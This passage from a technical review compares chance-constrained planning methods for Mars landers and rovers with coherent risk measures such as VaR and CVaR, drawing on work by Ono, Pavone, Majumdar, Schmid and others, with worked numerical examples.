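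They compared the two methods on a vehicle that moves at constant speed for 20 steps and can only steer. Its cost at each step is its squared distance from the centre of the map. On the second of their two maps, the forbidden area covers the centre, so the lowest-cost positions are unsafe.

| Required safety | Exact method | 2015 method | Extra cost of the 2015 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (first map) | 7,260 | 7,580 | 4% |
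| 60% (second map) | 4,122 | 5,822 | 41% |
| 10% (second map) | 1,522 | 4,113 | 170% |

The 2015 method counts every step in the forbidden area as a violation, while the exact method counts each failed run once. If a failed run typically spends four steps there, a limit of 0.4 expected violations allows only 10% of runs to fail, although a 60% safety requirement would allow 40%. Counting every step also changes the route. On the first map, the 2015 policy left the forbidden area as quickly as possible after entering it, even though the resulting path scored worse on the planning objective.

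These two effects can be separated. In the 90% comparison, Schmid and colleagues adjusted the penalties until both policies had an actual safety of 90%, so the 4% comes only from the different routes. At 10% safety, they ran the 2015 method with the true failure probability instead of its own estimate, and its cost fell from 4,113 to 3,330. Overstating the risk therefore accounts for about 30% of the difference from the exact method, and the repeated penalty accounts for the rest.

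The loss shrinks as the required safety approaches 100%, provided that a completely safe policy exists, because both methods then end up close to that policy and there is hardly any risk left to misjudge. If no policy is completely safe, the methods can disagree however heavily violations are penalized. In a three-step example from Schmid and colleagues, policy 1 has a 10% chance of failing at the first step and then stays in the forbidden area, while policy 2 has a 20% chance of failing at the last step. Policy 1 has 0.3 expected violations and policy 2 has 0.2, so if both do equally well on the objective, the 2015 method always chooses policy 2, which is twice as likely to fail.

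The large losses at 60% and 10% safety matter little for space missions. Spirit and Opportunity both had thresholds above 90%, and Boole's inequality causes no loss for a landing that can fail only at touchdown. The exact method helps more on a long rover drive, where one mistake can lead to many steps in a forbidden area.

### What the policy does after a failure

The exact method has its own drawback in that, once b is 0, the policy minimises cost without regard to safety. On the first map, a vehicle that had entered the forbidden area continued through it.

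Schmid and colleagues saw the same thing in a fishery model, where the aim was to maximize the catch over 100 time steps with a 75% chance of keeping the stock above a level from which it can recover. The exact policy yielded 130.13 units, compared with 121.69 for the 2015 recursion, partly because it allowed fishing to continue after a collapse until nothing was left. They warn that such policies may be "controversial" for many applications.

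The repeated penalty in the 2015 recursion didn't protect the fish throughout the period either. The policy preserved the stock for most of that time, then called for crashing it near the end, when only a few more penalties could apply. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a constant penalty for unsafe states doesn't necessarily lead to sensible behaviour.

The better penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a rover may drive briefly onto a slope steeper than its rules allow, each further step there adds danger, and the 2015 penalty, which applies at every such step, favors policies that turn back. When the violation is a crash, no later action matters, so penalizing each remaining step only makes early crashes count for more than late ones.

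For crashes, counting only the first violation in each run keeps the sum over stages from overstating the risk. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) do this in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*. Each run has at most one first violation, so the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to exactly the probability of failure.

### Assumptions and later work

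All of these guarantees depend on how accurate the model is. The 2015 algorithm needs known disturbances, an exactly observed state, and a hazard map that is complete when the computer works out the policy. The need for a complete map is a particular problem for the last correction before touchdown, which has to avoid rocks missing from the map, because a policy stored in advance can't account for a rock that the sensors discover on the way down.

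Dividing the terrain into cells adds another error. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) computed exact policies on a grid and then ran them on a vehicle that moves continuously. Safety fell from 90% to 86.35% in one task and from 60% to 55.81% in another. Their grid had only 11 by 11 cells, so the drop would be smaller on a fine map. But a mission with a 0.1% risk bound has far less room for error. The final landing error in the Mars test also had a standard deviation of about 0.67 m, less than the width of a cell. In 2026 Schmid and colleagues proved an upper limit on this loss of safety. On a regular grid, the limit shrinks in proportion to the cell size, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

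That growth is the main obstacle to using the 2015 method on richer problems. In *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, Lamarre, Malhotra (of JPL) and Kelly (2024) note that dynamic programming methods, including the 2015 algorithm, scale poorly because they go through every state. They plan for a solar-powered rover whose state includes its position, the time, its battery charge and the next place to visit. Random faults stop the rover about once every 5 km, for 10 hours each time. A fault that may be harmless in sunlight can drain the battery in a permanently shadowed crater.

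Their planner instead searches backwards from the places to visit for a route to follow if no faults occur. At each step, it uses a recovery policy computed in advance to look up the risk of failing to reach a safe, sunlit area if a fault occurs there. It accepts a route only if the total risk is within the bound, which was 2% in their medium-sized test, and it plans again after each fault. This search is fast but may not find the best route, and they left measuring how much worse its routes are for later work.

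Other methods relax the assumptions about what the planner knows. Lamarre and colleagues describe an earlier system called CLARK, which limits risk when the rover can observe only part of its state. Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, handle disturbances that have no convenient formula. Their method needs only a simulator that can draw random samples. A conventional optimiser computes a trajectory, then reinforcement learning trains corrections around it by trial and error in simulation. They tested the method on an Earth-to-Mars transfer and a rocket landing.

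Chaudhary and colleagues check a constraint by simulating many flights and requiring that all but the permitted fraction satisfy it. They acknowledge that this gives an empirical guarantee rather than an analytic one. As with the six failures in 10,000 runs, a tighter risk bound requires more simulated flights to check.

Cordiano and colleagues deal with continuous states and missions with no fixed end. They train an approximation of the costs offline, for example with a neural network, so the controller has less to compute during operation. Over an unlimited time, the chance of a first failure at each step must fall quickly enough to keep the total within the bound. This can happen if the disturbances die down, for instance, but a rover that faces the same small risk on every drive will eventually fail.

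These papers give no evidence that a mission has used the 2015 algorithm. Ono and colleagues tested it only in simulation and described on-board use as future work, which would require tests with more complex dynamics and a more compact way to store the policy. When Lamarre and colleagues reviewed chance-constrained planning for planetary exploration nine years later, they described the 2015 method as an approximation algorithm with error bounds and did not mention any use in flight.

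## Failure probability compared with coherent risk measures

A limit on failure probability accounts for how often a mission fails but not for how bad each failure is. While working on such limits, Pavone also argued that robots should judge risk by measures that account for the size of a loss. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) makes this case most fully. Anirudha Majumdar did the work as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford.

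Majumdar and Pavone start from the two measures that roboticists use most, the expected cost and the worst case. Few passengers would accept an autonomous car that only avoids crashing on average, but a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive. Many measures lie between these two, and Majumdar and Pavone ask which of them a robot could sensibly use.

### A deposit for every robot

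In "How Should a Robot Assess Risk?", Anirudha Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires owners to pay a deposit before operating a robot. The deposit is meant to cover potential costs such as fuel, repairs and crashes, so every cost must be expressed in money. If Z is the random cost, the risk ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one would ask for the largest possible cost.

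Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for a sensible deposit:

1. **Monotonicity:** if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
2. **Translation invariance:** a fixed extra charge of $1,000 raises the deposit by $1,000.
3. **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
4. **Subadditivity:** the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
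5. **Comonotone additivity:** if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum, with no discount for spreading the risk.
6. **Law invariance:** two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit, whichever events cause the costs.

A measure that satisfies the first four is called a coherent risk measure, a term from finance. Majumdar and Pavone recommend measures that satisfy all six.

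A risk measure that violates an axiom of coherence can lead a robot to make strange choices. Some roboticists measure risk as the expected cost plus the variance. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but it scores 3.75 while the second scores 3.4375, because the second controller's costs vary less. A robot that minimises this score picks the worse controller, which violates monotonicity.

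### VaR and CVaR

Value at Risk (VaR) is the cost that is exceeded with probability at most α, or more exactly the smallest such cost:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : Pr(Z > z) ≤ α }

Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst α fraction of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_{1−τ}(Z) dτ, with τ running from 1 − α to 1

A chance constraint is a limit on VaR because, by definition, VaR_α(Z) ≤ z exactly when Pr(Z > z) ≤ α. If Z is 0 for a safe mission and 1 for a failed one, VaR_Δ(Z) ≤ 0 means that the failure probability is at most Δ.

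Majumdar and Pavone use the following example against VaR:

| Probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of plan 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of plan 2 | 1 | 1.99 | 10,000,000,000 |

At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for plan 1 and 1.99 for plan 2, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses plan 2 and accepts a 20% chance of an enormous loss. VaR at this level does not measure how large the losses are in the worst 30% of cases. CVaR is the average loss over those cases, which is (0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.3, or about 2.67, for plan 1 and about 6.7 billion for plan 2, so a robot that minimises CVaR chooses plan 1.

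No space agency would set α at 30%, but a stricter level only shrinks the part of the tail that VaR leaves out. At α = 1%, for example, VaR is unaffected by the size of a loss that has a 0.9% probability.

VaR is also not subadditive. Suppose each of two rovers has an independent 0.8% chance of a $100 million loss. At α = 1%, the VaR of each rover is zero. The chance of losing at least one is 1.59%, so the VaR of the pair is $100 million. The CVaR of each rover is $80 million, and that of the pair is about $101 million, less than the $160 million sum of the two.

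| Measure | Axioms satisfied |
|---|---|
| Expected cost, worst case, CVaR | all six |
| VaR | all except subadditivity |
| Standard semi-deviation (expected cost plus a charge for the spread above it) | all except comonotone additivity |
| Entropic risk (based on an exponential of the cost) | monotonicity, translation invariance, law invariance |
| Expected cost plus variance | law invariance |

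### When failure is all or nothing

The case against VaR is much weaker when there is only one kind of failure. Majumdar and Pavone themselves write that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but cause problems when costs vary in size. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), including Pavone, likewise call VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*.

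A short calculation shows why. Let the cost be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is at most α, the worst α fraction of outcomes contains all the failures and some successes, so its average is:

CVaR_α(Z) = p/α

If p is larger than α, the worst fraction contains only failures and CVaR is 1. A limit c on CVaR, with c below 1, is therefore the same as requiring p ≤ cα. For example, limiting CVaR to 0.1 at α = 10% limits the failure probability to 1%.

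The same is true of every measure that satisfies the six axioms, because each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, according to a theorem that Majumdar and Pavone cite. For an all-or-nothing cost, each CVaR depends only on p and never falls as p rises, so none of these measures can rank a plan with a higher failure probability as safer. Some of them do give the same value to plans with different failure probabilities. The worst case, for instance, is 1 for any plan that could fail.

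When losses vary in size, a limit on CVaR is stricter than the matching chance constraint. CVaR is the average of the worst α fraction of losses and VaR is the smallest of them, so CVaR is always at least as high as VaR. If the CVaR of a rover's drive length at α = 1% is at most 1,000 m, the chance of a drive longer than 1,000 m is at most 1%. The reverse isn't true, because a chance constraint doesn't limit how far the rare longer drives can exceed 1,000 m.

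The 2015 algorithm by Ono and colleagues actually limits the expected number of violations, so it doesn't fit neatly into the VaR category either. An expected value satisfies all six axioms, but this is a limited advantage because a 1% chance of one violation and a 0.1% chance of ten have the same expected number.

CVaR has a practical drawback for missions that can end in a crash. To combine the drive and the crash in one cost, an engineer has to express the crash penalty in metres of driving, an arbitrary choice that chance constraints were meant to avoid. In the earlier example, site A has a 600 m drive and a 2% risk, and site B has a 640 m drive and a 0.1% risk. If the drives are fixed and a crash adds a penalty of L, the CVaR at α = 5% is 600 + 0.4L for A and 640 + 0.02L for B. The planner switches to B at a penalty of about 105 m, compared with 2,105 m when it uses expected cost. It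 is much more cautious for any given penalty, but the engineer still has to guess the penalty.

### Judgements that change during a mission

The six axioms don't address time consistency, which matters when a planner makes decisions in stages. Time consistency means that if a planner judges one plan no riskier than another in every state tomorrow, it also judges that plan no riskier today. A static measure, which is applied once, at the start, to the total cost, can fail this test even if it is coherent.

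Suppose that under one plan, a lander will come down on one of two plains with equal probability. On the first plain, the rover's drive is certain to be 600 m. On the second, it is 1,000 m with a probability of 25% and 200 m otherwise. At α = 50%, the CVaR is 600 m on either plain. Before landing, however, the worst half of all outcomes consists of the 1,000 m drives (12.5% of all cases) and most of the 600 m drives (37.5%), which gives a CVaR of 700 m. A second plan, whose drive is always 650 m, therefore looks safer than the first before landing but riskier after landing, whichever plain the lander is on.

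Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar case with CVaR at α = 2/3, where a decision maker initially rejects a plan that would be acceptable in every state one step later. Chow and Pavone (2015) give an example of the opposite error in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control*. Two random moves each go up or down, with a cost of 100 if they differ. The chance of "up" is either 40% or 60%, and the risk is the higher of the two expected costs. Before the first move, the risk is 48, since both probabilities give 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100. After it, the risk is 60 whichever way the move went. A fixed cost of 50 therefore looks riskier than the gamble at the start but safer one step later.

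Failure probability can't produce such reversals. By the law of total probability:

Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(state i) × Pr(failure from state i)

The failure probability today is a weighted average of the possible failure probabilities tomorrow, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If two plans lead to the same states with the same probabilities, and one plan has a lower failure probability in each state, that plan also has a lower failure probability overall.

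A plan can meet a fixed limit on failure probability at the start of a mission and exceed it later. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a strong gust, and the mission fails with a probability of 5% after a gust and 0.5% without one. The overall risk is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%, which meets a limit of 1%. But if controllers apply the same limit again after a gust, they will find the plan unacceptable. This helps to explain why Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, list probability constraints among the static approaches that can lead to inconsistent behaviour.

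Chow and Pavone's solution is to let the limit change with the state. At each stage the planner chooses an action and a new limit for every possible next state, so that the combined risk stays within the current limit. In the gust example, the new limits could be 5% after a gust and 0.5% otherwise. This takes a lot of computation because the planner has to choose all the new limits at once, in an optimisation that can be large and is generally not convex. They illustrated the method with a maintenance problem that has two states and two stages.

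The 2015 algorithm avoids most of this difficulty by applying the same penalty λ to a violation in every state. After a gust, its policy is still the best one for that penalty. The controllers would have a reason to change the plan only if they insisted on meeting the original 1% limit.

### Nested measures and what they cost

For decisions in stages, Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested risk measures. The planner applies a one-step measure such as CVaR at the last stage, adds the cost of the stage before, applies the measure again, and works back to the start:

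ρ(Z₀, …, Z_N) = Z₀ + ρ₀( Z₁ + ρ₁( Z₂ + … + ρ_{N−1}(Z_N) … ) )

This removes the reversal in the landing example. The CVaR is 600 m on both plains, so the nested value before landing is also 600 m, and the plan looks safer than the fixed 650 m both before and after landing. The calculation also works backward, as dynamic programming does. Both Chow and Pavone papers use a theorem by the operations researcher Andrzej Ruszczyński, which shows that under mild conditions every time-consistent measure has this nested form.

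Majumdar and Pavone concede that a nested measure is harder to interpret than a single measure of the total cost, and they leave open whether this can be avoided. Suppose a mission fails only if an event with a 10% probability happens at each of two stages, so the failure probability is 1%. With α = 10% and a cost of 1 for failure and 0 for success, the ordinary CVaR is 0.1. The nested CVaR is 1, the same as for a mission that is certain to fail, because each stage multiplies the risk by ten. An engineer could hardly use that figure to set a requirement like the 91% threshold for Spirit.

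Expected values are an exception, since nesting them gives the ordinary expected value of the total. Failure probability is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if failure occurs and 0 otherwise, so it is both time-consistent and easy to interpret. These are good reasons to keep using it for a mission with only one kind of failure.

### Two lines of work at the same time

The dates don't support reading the 2017 paper as Pavone's change of mind about the 2015 one. Chow and Pavone presented their work on time-consistent constraints at the American Control Conference in 2013 and their predictive-control paper there in 2014, although both appeared online only in late 2015. In the 2013 paper, they used the Mars landing and driving problem from Pavone's 2012 study with JPL as a motivating example and named planetary missions as a future application.

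Ono and colleagues cite the 2014 paper as one of several approaches to risk-aware decisions. They chose chance constraints because requirements for space missions are usually stated as a probability of success. Their paper appeared in a special issue that Pavone edited with Stefano Carpin of the University of California, Merced. The issue grew out of a July 2014 workshop. Pavone and Carpin write in *Guest Editorial* that one aim of the workshop was to inform roboticists about modern risk theory.

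Pavone continued to work on both failure probability and coherent risk measures. In 2015 he co-authored *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, on CVaR, with Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar and Shie Mannor. In the same year, Chow and colleagues presented learning algorithms for both CVaR and chance constraints. They discounted future costs in the CVaR version, which they had designed with finance and marketing in mind, but not in the chance-constrained version, because in engineering a future threat is often as important as a present one. The 2016 study of lotteries between policies again limited the probability of failure. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017), whose authors include Singh, Chow, Majumdar and Pavone, returned to nested risk measures.

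### A rover study that chose coherent risk

In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a study from Caltech and JPL, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues cite the 2015 algorithm as an example of chance constraints. They use coherent risk measures instead, quoting Majumdar and Pavone's view that robots need more "nuanced" assessments of risk.

They simulated a rover on grids in which obstacles covered a quarter of the cells. Hitting an obstacle cost 10, and each move used 2 units of a limited fuel budget. To test whether the plans could cope with errors in the map, they gave some obstacles a 20% chance of shifting by one cell. They compared expected cost, CVaR and entropic value at risk (EVaR), a coherent measure that is never lower than CVaR, and ran each policy 100 times. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

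| Grid | Expected cost | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 15 × 15 | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| 20 × 20 | 21% | 5% | 2% |

The advantage over expected cost is too large to be chance, although 100 runs are too few to separate CVaR from EVaR. But the study does not test a chance-constrained policy. Its baseline is the ordinary penalty method with one fixed penalty, and a penalty above 10 might have reduced the collisions too. Ahmadi and colleagues also judge the policies by how often they fail, which a chance constraint limits directly.

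Coherent measures protect against errors in the model, because each one equals the highest expected cost over a set of possible probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the model does. The 2015 algorithm lacks this protection because it treats the probabilities as known. For a single all-or-nothing decision, an engineer could get the same protection by dividing the risk bound by 1/α. Over many stages, a nested measure protects against a new error at each step, which a tighter overall bound doesn't do.

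This protection requires more computation. Ahmadi and colleagues needed 10.5 seconds to solve the CVaR problem with 400 states, compared with 1.6 seconds for expected cost. The 2015 Mars simulation had ten thousand times as many states per stage.

### Risk measures as regulation

Majumdar and Pavone suggest that their imaginary agency could become real, with regulators requiring self-driving cars and drones to use "officially-approved" risk metrics. They point to banking, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014. They consider drone safety already a pressing question for the Federal Aviation Administration, and ask how roboticists can engage lawmakers on how to evaluate risk.

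The comparison with banking works best for robots whose accidents range from a scratched door to a death, and whose owners could insure them. It works less well for a planetary lander, because a bank's losses are in money and vary continuously, whereas a lander mostly either survives or doesn't, and there is no agreed price for losing it. Majumdar and Pavone allow that some applications may not need all six axioms. For example, they doubt that subadditivity means much for a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, since it can't do the two tasks separately.
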